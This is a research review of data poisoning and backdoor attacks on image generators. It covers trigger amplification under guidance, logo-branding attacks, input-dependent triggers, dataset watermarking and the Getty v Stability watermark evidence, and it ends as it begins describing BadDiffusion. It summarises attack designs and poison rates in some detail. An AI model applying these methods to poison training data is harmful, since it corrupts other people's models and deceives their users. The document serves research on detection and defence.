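At a weight of 1, wrong objects with a square made up 49.0% of the output, almost exactly their share of the training data. The total surplus was five points, which is small but about three times the sampling error. A weight of 1 is mild guidance in Ho and Salimans's formula, but in much of the software for Stable Diffusion it means no guidance, so it isn't clear whether the remaining surplus would persist without guidance.

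Raising the guidance weight from 1 to 10 increased amplification, meaning the surplus of triggers over the training data, more than fivefold. Pan and colleagues conclude that guidance matters less than the poison rate. That is true of the total share of pictures with the trigger, but a higher poison rate also puts more triggers into the training data.

The four groups of pictures also fit an explanation based on guidance, although Pan and colleagues do not derive one. Guidance favours pictures whose features indicate the caption, and the poisoned data has two such features, the truck and the square. Guidance should therefore most favour trucks with squares, which have both features, and nearly eliminate dogs without squares, which have neither. Dogs without squares made up only 0.5% of the output. If the model had combined objects and squares independently, keeping each at its training frequency,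 it would have drawn as many dogs without squares as trucks with squares.

The sampling method also affects how often the trigger appears. On CIFAR10, Pan and colleagues switched to a sampler that adds more randomness during generation, and the share of pictures with the trigger fell from 88.4% to 63.5%, compared with a training share of 50%. They think the added randomness makes it harder for the model to reproduce the trigger.

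Research on bias in image generators supports this emphasis on sampling. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on data with a misleading correlation, such as one between a digit and its colour. Without changing the trained model, they could strengthen or weaken the correlation in its output by changing the sampler's settings. They suggest that guidance pulls pictures towards the average of their class, which usually has the correlated feature. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) also found that diffusion models with guidance amplify such correlations, and used this to build a deliberately biased model for correcting classifiers. A planted trigger is an extreme case of a misleading correlation, so the same mechanism plausibly applies.

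Roos and colleagues also warn that apparent amplification can come from a poor baseline. They cite a study by Seshadri and colleagues of gender in Stable Diffusion's pictures of people at work. Much of the apparent amplification disappeared after the study accounted for the difference between detailed training captions and short test prompts. This objection does not apply to the ImageNette and Caltech15 results, because Pan and colleagues used the same captions for training and testing.

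### A pattern that became rarer instead

Image generators do not always amplify a poisoned pattern. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) used an image editor to blend a company logo into training pictures, on objects such as backpacks, and left the captions unchanged. They fine-tuned SDXL, a larger successor of Stable Diffusion 1.4, on 3,000 pictures. The logo appeared in 10.5% of the generated pictures when 25% of the training pictures had it, in 25.6% when half had it, and in 45% when all had it.

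Some of this shortfall may come from the measurement. The logos changed style to suit each picture, and Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can miss heavily stylised ones. The shortfall is also consistent with the guidance explanation. The logo appeared under all sorts of captions, so it did not help to distinguish one caption from another, and guidance should not have favoured it.

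Jang and colleagues then tied the logo to particular words, which made the attack much more efficient. They put the logo in 10% of the training pictures and added the phrase "4K, high quality" only to those pictures' captions. The logo then appeared in 51.5% of the pictures generated from prompts with that phrase. When they put the logo on pictures of backpacks instead, the figure was 61%. If no other captions already contained the phrase, every training picture captioned with it had the logo, and the model reproduced the logo only about half as often as it appeared in those pictures. The results look like five- or sixfold amplification only when compared with the overall 10% poison rate.

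Amplification may therefore depend on the link between pattern and caption as well as on the trigger. The experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this, including the model, the training method and the way each pattern was inserted. Running Pan and colleagues' attack with the square spread evenly over all ten captions would help, because the surplus should disappear if guidance is causing it.

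### What changes at a poison rate of about 5%

The mix of bad pictures changes as the poison rate rises. At 1%, the surplus on ImageNette is mostly real trucks with a square, and wrong objects with a square are rarer than in the matching training data. From about 5%, wrong objects with a square are at least as common as in training, and their share keeps rising. At 5%, they made up 33.8% of the output, compared with 33.0% in training, while trucks with a square made up 16.4% of the output.

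Pan and colleagues call this change a phase transition, a physics term for an abrupt change such as water freezing, but four poison rates are too few to show that the change is abrupt. They also write that most of the amplification at high rates comes from wrong objects. Wrong objects do make up most of the pictures with triggers, but not most of the surplus over the training data. At a 10% poison rate, wrong objects exceeded their training share by 4.4 percentage points, while trucks with a square, which should not exist at all, contributed 19.4 points.

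They consider the shift unsurprising, because a higher poison rate means more false captions. This explains why wrong objects become more common, but not why they are *under*-represented at low rates. Perhaps Stable Diffusion had already learned from its original training what a garbage truck looks like, so a few false captions could not override this, while nothing it had learned conflicted with a square in the corner. Comparing a fine-tuned model with one trained from scratch on the same pictures would test this.

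### Poisoning duplicated pictures

Image generators are more likely to copy training pictures that occur several times in the data. Pan and colleagues tested whether poisoning interacts with this tendency. They trained one model on ImageNette with the trigger on randomly chosen pictures and another with the trigger on pictures that had duplicates in the training set. They used SSCD, the copy-detection score, to find the 200 generated pictures closest to a training picture. The scores were mostly below 0.3 with random poisoning, but many were far higher with poisoned duplicates.

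They also trained on the same pictures with and without poisoning. Their three examples of copied pictures scored 0.54, 0.53 and 0.49 with the poison, and the three examples without it scored 0.31, 0.31 and 0.42. They conclude that poisoning worsens copying.

However, the trigger may not be the cause. Poisoning a picture also changes its caption, and Pan and colleagues generated their Stable Diffusion pictures with the target caption. Poisoning the duplicates therefore gives them the same caption that the test uses. With random poisoning, most duplicates keep captions that the test never uses, so the model has less opportunity to copy them. The study lacks a control model trained on duplicates with false captions but no trigger, and scored for copying in the same way.

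Duplicates, in turn, had little effect on the attack. The share of wrong objects with a trigger rose by 4.0 points on ImageNette at a 5% rate, from 33.8% to 37.8%, but by only 0.5 points at 10%. On Caltech15, it rose by 2.3 and 3.9 points at the same rates. Trucks or binoculars with a trigger became slightly more common in all four cases, by 0.3 to 1.9 points. With 1,000 pictures per model, the sampling error of such a difference is around two points, so no single increase is convincing, although all eight shares rose.

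This experiment connects poisoning with memorisation, but the main results do not depend on memorisation. A truck with a square is a new combination, and a model can produce it without copying any training picture.

### Finding the poison in generated pictures

Pan and colleagues see a benefit for defenders, who could train a generator on a suspect dataset and search its output for poison instead of searching the dataset. They tried three existing detectors on both the generated pictures and the training data, with three datasets, two triggers and three poison rates. The detectors had a higher AUC on the generated pictures in all 54 comparisons.

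The gain varied widely. The detector Cognitive Distillation looks for a small part of a picture that is enough to determine a classifier's output. Its AUC for Hello Kitty on Caltech15 at a 1% rate rose from 0.551, hardly better than guessing, to 0.803. For the square on ImageNette at 10%, where detection was already easy, its AUC rose from 0.948 to 0.983. The smallest gain, with another detector, was from 0.795 to 0.796.

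Pan and colleagues credit trigger amplification for the gains in these tests, but adding more poisoned pictures of the same kind does not change the AUC, which compares a random poisoned picture with a random clean one. For at least two of the detectors, they also used a classifier trained on the original dataset, so the extra triggers in the output could not have made that classifier more sensitive. The trigger must instead be easier to distinguish in each generated picture. The reason is unknown, but the generator may be simplifying everything else.

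The method is also slow. Each training run took about a day on four graphics processors, whereas a defender can run the detectors directly on the suspect pictures.

### Why more triggers can mean a weaker backdoor

The most counterintuitive result is that a classifier trained on the generated pictures can be far less vulnerable to the attack than one trained on the poisoned dataset. With the square on ImageNette at a 1% poison rate, the attack succeeded 87.7% of the time against a classifier trained on the poisoned dataset, but only 0.9% of the time against one trained on the same number of pictures from the poisoned generator. These success rates are averages over five experiments; in an earlier version of the paper, Pan and colleagues gave 87.1% and 0.65% for a single run. Accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 99.5% to 97.1%.

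The labels explain this. In the poisoned dataset, a dog with a square is labelled "truck". Nothing about the dog suggests a truck, so the classifier can get the label right only by relying on the square. At a 1% rate, the generator keeps the trigger but in effect corrects many of the false labels, because most of its pictures with a square show real trucks. The classifier can recognise the trucks themselves and has much less need to rely on the square.

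This account predicts that the protection will fail as wrong objects become more common, and the results for the square trigger on ImageNette fit this prediction. The table shows attack success rates in per cent for all the triggers Pan and colleagues tried, including WaNet, which warps the picture slightly instead of adding anything to it.

| Dataset and trigger | Poisoned data, 1% | Generated data, 1% | Poisoned data, 5% | Generated data, 5% |
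|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, square | 87.7 | 0.9 | 99.7 | 52.5 |
| ImageNette, Hello Kitty | 67.5 | 0.9 | 97.2 | 10.8 |
| ImageNette, WaNet | 97.2 | 1.6 | 99.7 | 3.2 |
| Caltech15, square | 96.1 | 1.5 | 99.9 | 10.4 |
| Caltech15, Hello Kitty | 81.4 | 42.3 | 95.5 | 65.8 |
| Caltech15, WaNet | 91.0 | 30.5 | 99.8 | 51.6 |

Some of these cases are weak. On Caltech15, a substantial backdoor remained with two of the three triggers even at the 1% rate, and clean accuracy fell by at least about nine percentage points. The type of classifier also matters. With the square trigger on ImageNette at the 5% rate, two other standard networks trained on generated images still had attack success rates of 72.5% and 70.7%.

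The Caltech15 results also don't fit the explanation well. At a 5% poisoning rate, 52.8% of the generated "binoculars" were wrong objects with a square, a larger share than on ImageNette, yet the attack success rate was only 10.4%. Hello Kitty was the more harmful trigger on Caltech15 but the less harmful one on ImageNette. Some other factor must matter, such as how sharply the generator draws the trigger, or whether it keeps the trigger at all.

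Pan and colleagues also used the poisoned diffusion model as a classifier. The model adds noise to a picture, predicts the noise under each possible caption and chooses the caption with the smallest error. On CIFAR10 at a 1% poisoning rate, the attack succeeded 62.4% of the time, against 99.4% for an ordinary classifier. When the researchers ignored the largest 10% of errors, the success rate fell to 13.6%. The largest errors were around the trigger, because the model predicts the trigger well under the target caption but badly under any other. This is further evidence that the model tied the trigger to the caption as a separate, local feature.

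### Correct labels do not always make the pictures safe

In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about generated training data. They used clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker adds the trigger to pictures of the target class and leaves the labels correct. They trained a diffusion model on CIFAR10 with a faint striped trigger on every picture of the target class, then trained a classifier on equal numbers of real and generated pictures. The attack success rate was 99.6%, compared with 96.8% for a conventional attack with the same overall poison rate of 5%.

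The generated pictures had correct labels, so correct labels alone cannot explain the protection that Pan and colleagues found. The share of poisoned pictures may explain the difference. About half of the target class in Lu and colleagues' mixed dataset carried the trigger, enough for a classifier to associate it with that class. At Pan and colleagues' 1% poisoning rate, only 9% of the training pictures with the target caption carried it, and even after amplification most of the generated trucks had no square. A poisoned generator may therefore be more likely to pass on a backdoor when its training data is heavily poisoned. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026), an attack that alters the training procedure, also produced pictures that backdoored classifiers.

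Pan and colleagues also tried clean-label poisoning, in which the captions stay correct. At a 5% poisoning rate on ImageNette, 82% of the generated trucks had the trigger and none of the generated pictures showed the wrong object. If 5% again means a share of the whole dataset, about half of the training trucks were poisoned, so the model amplified the trigger without any false captions. Pan and colleagues do not regard this as a full attack, because the user still gets a truck.

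Lu and colleagues' results offer less support for amplification when only half of the target pictures had the trigger. The attack success rate with the striped trigger then fell to 76.3%, compared with 91.4% for the matching conventional attack. If the generator had amplified the trigger, its pictures should have been at least as effective. Lu and colleagues say the model reproduced the trigger less consistently. However, the attack success rate only indirectly measures how often the trigger appears, and they used a guidance weight of 1.8, at which Pan and colleagues' results would suggest a smaller surplus. Fine-tuning can also fail almost completely. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 in the ordinary way on a faint trigger that varied from picture to picture, the resulting classifier had an attack success rate of only 2.5%.

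A pattern can also pass from one generator to the next. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a second model on unfiltered pictures from a poisoned one, and it drew the logo too. The result was comparable to training directly on a dataset with the same share of logos. Since their models drew the logo less often than it occurred in training, the logo would probably become rarer with each generation. A trigger that the generator amplifies could become more common, but only if each new model keeps the same captions and similar sampling settings.

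### From ten captions to a web-scale dataset

Apart from the small CIFAR10 model, Pan and colleagues' results come from fine-tuning a model already trained on a huge collection of other pictures. Their datasets have ten or fifteen captions, each repeated word for word across hundreds of pictures. A dataset collected from the web has millions of different captions, and users' prompts rarely match any of them exactly. A link between a square and one exact caption may be easier to learn, and easier for guidance to exaggerate, than a link spread over many descriptions of the same thing.

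Their data closest to realistic was a subset of LAION, a large collection of pictures and captions from the web. They chose pictures whose captions did not mention dogs, added a trigger and rewrote the captions to be about a dog. When they asked the model for dogs, the trigger appeared in 72.2% of the pictures when it was the square and 75.6% when it was Hello Kitty. But the subset contained only 500 pictures, and the size of any amplification is unknown without the number of genuine dog pictures among them.

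A larger dataset does not necessarily make poisoning harder. Amplification depends on the poisoned share of images with a given caption, and any one subject occupies only a small part of a large dataset. An attacker who chooses a rare subject could therefore poison a high share of its images with a tiny overall poison rate. Jang and colleagues relied on this when they tied their logo to a single word.

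Another limit is that the evidence for backdoors passing through generated data comes mostly from diffusion models, as the survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) notes. It is unclear whether this carries over to flow-based generators, which learn a velocity that moves noise towards a picture instead of predicting the noise. Jang and colleagues poisoned one flow-based generator, FLUX, by training it on pictures that all contained the logo. The logo then appeared in 23.9% of the pictures FLUX generated, so the model reproduced the pattern but fell well short of amplifying it.

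## Which injected patterns image generators keep and which they lose

The square and the Hello Kitty overlay in Pan and colleagues' experiments were easy to learn because they were the same in every poisoned picture. Kang and colleagues give the strongest argument that generators lose triggers computed separately from each picture. They treat a generator as a lossy compressor whose limited capacity makes it keep the features that many training pictures share and lose much of the detail peculiar to each one. A false label should survive this compression because it is simple, but a trigger that changes with the picture may not.

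### An attack that relies on losing the trigger

Kang and colleagues turned this argument into an attack on continual learning, in which a classifier learns a series of tasks one after another, such as telling 0 from 1 and then 2 from 3. The user can't keep the old pictures, and without them the classifier's accuracy on earlier tasks collapses. Generative replay is a common remedy. The user trains a generator on the labelled pictures from each task and later mixes its output into the data for new tasks, so that the classifier keeps training on the old tasks too.

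The attacker adds a trigger and a false label to some of the current task's pictures. If the generator loses the trigger but keeps the false label, the replayed data train the classifier to put ordinary pictures in the wrong class, and its accuracy on the old task falls. The attack would fail if the generator copied the training data exactly, because the classifier would keep its backdoor but still classify clean pictures correctly.

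A static trigger is useless for this purpose because generators replay it easily. Kang and colleagues therefore used a network $B$ that computes a separate trigger $B(x)$ for each picture $x$. For pairs of pictures $x$ and $\hat x$, training reduces the ratio

$$\frac{\|x-\hat x\|}{\|B(x)-B(\hat x)\|},$$

which pushes the two triggers apart even when the pictures are similar. Some further pictures receive another picture's trigger but keep their correct label. From these, the classifier learns to respond to a trigger only on its own picture.

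In the main experiment on handwritten digits, Kang and colleagues gave 25% of the pictures a trigger and a false label and another 15% a mismatched trigger. Each trigger could change 5% of the pixels. Accuracy on the current task stayed close to 100%, but accuracy on earlier tasks, which had stayed high with unpoisoned replay, fell to around 25%. When they cut both shares to 5%, accuracy on earlier tasks stayed above 70%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy on earlier tasks fell to zero, although replay worked less well there even on clean data.

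### What the generator kept of each trigger

Forgetting is only indirect evidence that a trigger has disappeared, since badly drawn pictures could also cause forgetting. Kang and colleagues therefore trained an adversarial network to draw digits that match a given label, varied the share of training pictures with a trigger, and used a detector to count the triggers in the output. The static trigger, a white square in the top left corner, appeared in almost the same share of generated pictures as of training pictures. The input-dependent trigger appeared in only 40% of generated pictures when 90% of the training pictures had it.

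The detector learned from training pictures, in which the triggers are sharp, so the 40% may leave out triggers that the generator drew too poorly to recognise. Kang and colleagues observe that the generator tends to turn input-dependent triggers into something like random noise, so triggers counted as lost may often be badly degraded instead.

Kang and colleagues also tested whether the remains of the trigger could still do harm, by training a new classifier on the output of a generator whose training data was 25% poisoned. With the static trigger, the attack success rate against this classifier was 100%. With the input-dependent trigger it was zero, so the generator had kept too little of that trigger to install a backdoor.

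In this test, the attack success rate is the share of pictures with triggers that the classifier gets wrong, so a score of zero means that it classified almost all of them correctly. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the false labels survive. If the generator had paired many ordinary-looking pictures with false labels, the new classifier should have made mistakes on pictures with and without triggers. The correct labels may have outnumbered the false ones, and Kang and colleagues report that the overall share of mislabelled pictures from their generators was not high. Their evidence therefore shows the loss of the trigger more convincingly than the survival of the false labels.

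Both tests used one generative adversarial network and small pictures of digits. Diffusion models may show the same loss, since fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on images containing Lu and colleagues' faint, varying trigger passed on almost none of the backdoor.

### Variety alone does not remove a pattern

Kang and colleagues found that varying a trigger does not necessarily make it disappear. They put a square, triangle or circle into each training picture, in a random colour and at a random position. A generative adversarial network easily reproduced the shapes, including in colours and at positions between those in its training data.

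The random shapes are independent of the pictures behind them. If $x$ is a picture and $s$ a shape, the generator has to learn the distribution $p(x)\,p(s)$, and it can learn the two parts separately. An input-dependent trigger is a function of the picture, $s = B(x)$, so the generator has to learn that function. Kang and colleagues suggest that this takes many more examples and more capacity than their generators had, but they leave a theoretical analysis to future work. The explanation fits the noise they observed, since a generator that has learned roughly where triggers go, but not which trigger belongs to which picture, might well draw a blurred mixture of them.

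Some researchers plant marks in training pictures to recognise a model's output later or to find out whether someone has used their pictures without permission. These marks are harmless, but a model may likewise keep or lose them, and some also depend on the picture they are added to.

Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models*, trained one network to hide a 100-bit code in a picture and a second, the decoder, to read it back. They hid the same code in every training picture and then trained several generative adversarial networks in the usual way. On pictures of faces, the decoder recovered 98% of the bits from the output of ProGAN and 99% from its successors StyleGAN and StyleGAN2. The lowest figure in any experiment was 93%, for ProGAN's pictures of bedrooms. Guessing would get half of the bits right on average, and the chance of getting even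 75 out of 100 right is less than one in a million.

By contrast, Yu and colleagues could not recover messages from StyleGAN2's output when they used conventional steganography, the older craft of hiding messages in files. They tried two programs that hide a message by altering the frequency coefficients in JPEG compression, and recovered only 51% and 53% of the bits, about what guessing would give.

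Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the discriminator, the deep network that trains the generator to match common image patterns, including very faint ones. They think a mark gives the discriminator a pattern to match only if a comparable deep network made the mark. But they tested this contrast on only one generator, and another explanation is plausible. Their decoder still reads most of the code after moderate blurring, added noise or JPEG compression, so it can read an imperfect copy. A conventional program may need almost exact coefficient values, in which case some trace of the older marks could have survived in a form that the programs couldn't read.

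The learned codes narrow Kang and colleagues' claim. The hiding network receives the picture as well as the code, so the change it makes can differ from one picture to the next, yet the mark survives. Yu and colleagues trained their marks so that a single decoder could find the same message in every picture, which gives the marks something in common, whereas Kang and colleagues trained their triggers to be as unlike one another as possible. Whether a generator keeps the marks seems to depend on whether they share a regularity it can learn, rather than on whether their pixels are identical.

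A third kind of mark, a slight warp, supports this reading. In *DIAGNOSIS*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) bent training pictures so that straight lines became a little wavy. They applied the same warping function to every marked picture, but its effect on the pixels depended on the picture's content. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on data containing these pictures and trained a classifier to recognise the warp. When every training picture was warped, 96% of the generated pictures were too.

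### Injected memorisation

Wang and colleagues call this effect "injected memorization". The term is wider than memorisation in the sense of near copies, because the model keeps one element of its training pictures, not the pictures themselves. They define its strength $\alpha$ as the probability that a generated picture carries the mark:

$$\alpha = P\big(M(\eta(i)) \in O_S\big).$$

Here $M$ is the model, $i$ a prompt, $O_S$ the set of marked pictures and $\eta$ a change to the prompt. In the unconditional form, $\eta$ changes nothing, so the mark should appear whatever the user types. In the trigger-conditioned form, $\eta$ adds the meaningless word "tq" to the start of the prompt, and the owner of the pictures puts the same word in the captions of the warped ones. The two forms correspond to unprompted and triggered reproduction.

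To check a suspect model, the owner generates $N$ pictures and measures the share $\alpha$ that the classifier flags. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model used the marked data if

$$\sqrt{N-1}\,(\alpha - \beta - \tau) > t\,\sqrt{\alpha - \alpha^2},$$

where $\beta$ is the classifier's false positive rate on unmarked pictures, $\tau$ is a safety margin of 5 percentage points and $t$ is a standard statistical cut-off, about 1.68 for 50 pictures. With 50 pictures and no false positives, the model fails the check if more than 13.1% of its output carries the warp.

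Across nine combinations of dataset, model and form of mark, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 20 models on marked data and 20 on clean data, and classified all of them correctly. On average, the classifier flagged 91.2% of the pictures from models fine-tuned on marked data and 5.1% of those from models fine-tuned on clean data. In these tests, the owner warped every picture for the unconditional mark and 20% of them for the trigger-conditioned mark. The method also worked on VQ Diffusion, a different type of diffusion model, after standard training.

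The warp can be hard to learn despite this near-perfect record, because the check pools 50 pictures and even a model that reproduces the warp only a third of the time will usually fail it. Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *EnTruth*, instead judged each model by one picture at a time and reported an F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms and is 1 when there are neither. For the warp with a cue, the score ranged from 0.98 on cartoons with Stable Diffusion 1.4 down to 0.59 on sketches with Stable Diffusion 2. They conclude that the warp is hard for diffusion models to learn.

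### How visible the pattern is to the model

Image generators reproduce a stronger warp more reliably. When Wang and colleagues warped every training picture at the lowest strength they tried, 76% of the generated pictures carried the warp. Doubling the strength raised this to 96%, and tripling it raised it to 100%. Stronger warping also lowered picture quality, with the Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) rising from 210 at the lowest strength to 262 at four times that strength.

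Ren and colleagues went further in this direction and used a pattern that anyone can see. They generated a picture of something with a blank area, such as a billboard or a screen, and filled the area with a different image each time. The frame is the template and the filling is the foreground. In their definition, two pictures $x_1$ and $x_2$ belong to the same templated set if

$$\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\| \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \|\neg f(x_1)-\neg f(x_2)\| \ge c,$$

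where $f$ selects the template, $\neg f$ selects the rest, $\epsilon$ is small and $c$ is larger. In other words, the templates must be nearly identical and the foregrounds clearly different. A made-up word at the start of the captions serves as the cue.

Stable Diffusion reproduced the templates almost perfectly. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of it on three datasets, with templates in 0.5% of the pictures, and the F1 score was between 0.987 and 1 in all six cases. However, they prompted the models with captions from the training data, so the scores are weaker evidence that a model would reproduce the template on a new prompt.

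Sometimes only part of a template survived. When Ren and colleagues randomly cropped the training pictures, the model learned the template's shape but drew it in random colours. A detector that relied on colour would have missed the template.

Generators can also keep patterns that people can't see. The codes Yu and colleagues planted are imperceptible without magnification. Ren and colleagues also tested FT-Shield, which adds an invisible watermark to every training picture, and found F1 scores of at least 0.99 when they fine-tuned the main network of Stable Diffusion. The score dropped to 0.455 when they used LoRA, a less compute-intensive method that trains a small set of additional weights, so a mark that survives one kind of training can be largely lost in another.

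Stable Diffusion and similar models learn only from the latents that an encoder makes of the pictures, not from pixels, so they may not receive everything people can see. If the encoder removes a faint mark, the diffusion model can't reproduce it, however regular or frequent the mark is. The effect of warp strength is consistent with this, but it could also arise because the diffusion model learns faint features less well.

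Experiments by Jang and colleagues also suggest that image generators reproduce prominent patterns more often. Before their main attack, they fine-tuned SDXL on pictures of a toy in various places and styles, with captions that never mentioned it. The toy then appeared in all of the generated pictures they examined, even when the prompt described an unrelated scene, such as a cosy campfire. In the main attack, they blended logos into the training pictures in a way that made them easy for people to overlook. The logos appeared in fewer than half of the generated pictures, even when every training picture had one. The experiments were not a controlled comparison, so the size of the object, the number of pictures or the length of training could also explain the difference.

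These marks may not be permanent. In *Exploiting Watermark-Based Defense Mechanisms*, Datta, Dai and colleagues (2024) reduced the detection rate of existing schemes to 50%, the same as guessing.

### How common the pattern is, and under which captions

Wang and colleagues measured how the share of warped training pictures affects the output. The table gives their results, in per cent, for both forms of the mark.

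| Training pictures with the warp | Output with the warp, unconditional | Output with the warp, prompts with "tq" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 92 |
| 5 | 2 | 100 |
| 10 | 12 | 100 |
| 20 | 14 | 100 |
| 50 | 38 | 100 |
| 100 | 96 | not tested |

The model seems to lose the unconditional warp, but it does not exaggerate the one with a cue. Every training picture with "tq" in its caption was warped, so the fair baseline for prompts with that word is 100%, and the model's 92% is slightly below it.

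The unconditional figures are also closer to the training share than they look. Each appears to rest on 50 pictures, so 38% means 19 pictures, and the 95% interval runs from about 25% to 51%, which just includes a true share of 50%. The figures are consistent with faithful reproduction or a mild shortfall, but don't support a large loss. The small sample also makes the unconditional check unreliable at low shares. At a training share of 10%, the warp appeared in 12% of the output, just under the 13.1% threshold, so the test could not distinguish the pattern from chance even though the model had kept it.

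A cue lets an owner mark far fewer pictures because the marked ones all share one kind of caption. Ren and colleagues' templates also depend on this. With templates in only 40 of a dataset's 20,000 pictures (0.2%), the F1 score was still 1. At 0.1%, a check based on a single generated picture mostly failed, but one based on 100 pictures reached an F1 score of 0.87.

Longer training also made the model reproduce the template more consistently. With templates in 0.5% of the training pictures, the single-picture check scored 0.08 after 5,000 steps and 1 after 20,000. The 100-picture check already scored 1 after 5,000 steps, so the model was reproducing the template by then, but inconsistently.

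Ren and colleagues also varied how similar the foregrounds were. Halfway through training, models had learned the templates with similar foregrounds better than those with dissimilar ones, but by the end detection was high for all of them. Kang and colleagues' input-dependent triggers could be an extreme case of this slower learning of less regular patterns, in which training ends long before the generator has learned the rule.

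Yu and colleagues' codes seem, by contrast, to need a high share. Wang and colleagues tried this method on Stable Diffusion with marks in 25% of the training pictures and failed to detect any of the ten models trained on them. They blame the low share, since the method assumes that every training picture carries the code. But failing to detect a mark is not the same as finding that the model has lost it. Suppose a quarter of the output contained the code with 99% of the bits correct and the rest contained nothing. The average accuracy would be

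$$0.25 \times 0.99 + 0.75 \times 0.5 \approx 0.62,$$

which is below the 75% that Yu and colleagues require. Counting the pictures that individually pass the 75% mark would show whether the code had survived in some of them. The experiment also changed the type of generator and the training method, so the low share may not be the only cause.

The choice of model has no consistent effect on how often a pattern appears. Jang and colleagues added logos to every picture in two datasets. On a set of varied, high-quality pictures, the logo appeared in 45% of SDXL's output and 28% of the older Stable Diffusion 1.5's. On a set of 78 tarot cards, the rates were 40% for SDXL and 45% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Picture resolution also differed between the models, and Jang and colleagues warn against comparing the models directly.

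### Stock-photo watermarks in Stable Diffusion

All of these experiments used deliberately planted patterns, mostly in small datasets, but Stable Diffusion's original training data contained a similar pattern by accident. Photo agencies stamp their names across preview images, and many of these images were collected from the web for the training data. Getty Images, one such agency, sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, partly because some generated pictures showed Getty's watermarks. The UK High Court of Justice's judgment in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (November 2025) sets out the evidence.

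The technical experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion produces what look like Getty watermarks, often distorted, because it trained on pictures that had them. They also agreed that, for this to happen, the watermark probably has to appear on many different pictures with different captions. If it appeared only on many copies of one picture, the model would memorise the whole picture instead. Variety in the rest of the picture thus helps a model learn the pattern as a separate feature, which also fits the results with templates.

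How often the watermarks appear depends heavily on the prompt. In September 2022, a user reported that prompts with the phrase "vector art" very often produced repeated watermarks of iStock, Getty's stock-image site. The next month, another user described a prompt that produced watermarks on well over half of the pictures. Getty's tests produced iStock watermarks with "vector art" in versions 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, and Getty watermarks with "news photo" in those versions and in 2.0 and 2.1. Professor Brox, Stability's expert, thought "news photo" made watermarks more likely because Getty's websites contain many news photos. Prompts with no obvious connection to a photo agency could also produce watermarks. One user of version 2.1 asked for a Japanese temple garden in blossom and saw something like Getty's watermark on half of the pictures.

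Stability ran 1,000 randomly chosen user prompts through four versions, with 4,000 generation requests for each, and found no watermarks, even from version 1.4, which produced them in Getty's tests. If prompts are the unit of sampling, zero out of 1,000 is still compatible with watermarks on up to about 0.3% of such prompts. Both experts thought that this sample probably understated how common watermarks were, partly because its prompts leaned towards art, and that Getty's prompts, many of them taken from its own captions, probably overstated it. The High Court of Justice concluded that it could not estimate the probability of a watermark from any of the experiments.

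Stability's internal messages contain the closest thing to a comparison of training data and output. In February 2023, an employee wrote that about half of the data for a model in development had watermarks, so watermarks were to be expected in its output. In March, a colleague reported that an early version of SDXL produced a watermark "every other generation". Together, these remarks suggest that the model reproduced watermarks at about the rate they appeared in its training data. But the remarks are informal impressions, may refer to different training runs, and concern watermarks in general, not only Getty's.

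The effect of removing watermarks from the data is better documented. Version 1.2 used a filter that excluded pictures with an estimated watermark probability above 50%, but enough watermarked pictures evidently remained for the model to learn from. Stability tried to clean the training data further before releasing SDXL, and the colleague who had seen a watermark every other time had not yet seen one from the newer test version. The judge found that accidental watermarks stopped being a problem in real use after SDXL's release. Getty tried 2,600 times to produce watermarks with SDXL and version 1.6 and failed, although other tests for the case produced one distorted watermark from SDXL and three from version 1.6. This sequence suggests that reducing the share of watermarked pictures in the training data made watermarks rarer in the output, though other changes between the versions could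 have contributed.

The legal outcome depended on the same differences between versions. The court found infringement involving identical marks and services only for iStock watermarks from the first generation of Stable Diffusion, according to *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a summary by the law firm CMS.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

The evidence suggests that an injected pattern is more likely to survive when it is regular enough for the model to learn, when it is strong enough for the model to pick up, and when it appears in a high share of the training pictures with a given kind of caption. The relative importance of these factors is uncertain because most experiments change several of them at once. For example, Kang and colleagues' central comparison is between a static trigger, a white square in a fixed corner, and input-dependent triggers that are both irregular and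 inconspicuous. The generator may have lost the input-dependent triggers because they were faint rather than because they were irregular.

A fairer test would use four triggers at the same poison rate: a bold and a faint static trigger, and a bold and a faint trigger computed from each picture. If the generator lost both computed triggers and kept both static ones, the cause would be dependence on the picture. If it lost both faint ones, visibility would be the better explanation. Repeating the test with more training pictures and longer training would show whether the generator can't learn the lost triggers or only learns them slowly. The comparison should also include a modern diffusion model, which has far more capacity than the networks Kang and colleagues trained on digits.

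Checking the encoder's role is easier and requires no training. A researcher can pass marked pictures through Stable Diffusion's encoder and straight back through its decoder, then look for the mark. If the mark is gone, the diffusion model could not have learned it. If it is still there but is missing from images generated after training, it was lost in the diffusion model or during sampling.

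## Backdoor attacks on generators and their relation to memorisation

Squares, logos and stock-photo watermarks appear in ordinary output, where anyone can see them, but an attacker who plants a backdoor wants the generator to look clean until someone supplies the trigger. Researchers often test such attacks with a single target picture, which the backdoored model reproduces almost exactly. A backdoor therefore partly resembles a memorised image that the model produces only when given the trigger.

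### A trigger hidden in the starting noise

Some diffusion models take no caption, so their only input is the random noise from which sampling starts. Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, hid the trigger in this noise. Their attack, BadDiffusion, made a face generator produce a particular picture of a cat whenever the starting noise contained a pair of eyeglasses. The model still produced faces from ordinary noise.

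Plain poisoning alters pictures or captions and leaves the training procedure alone. BadDiffusion also alters the way training mixes pictures with noise. For a poisoned example, the mixture at step $t$ is

$$x'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y + (1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t})\,r + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

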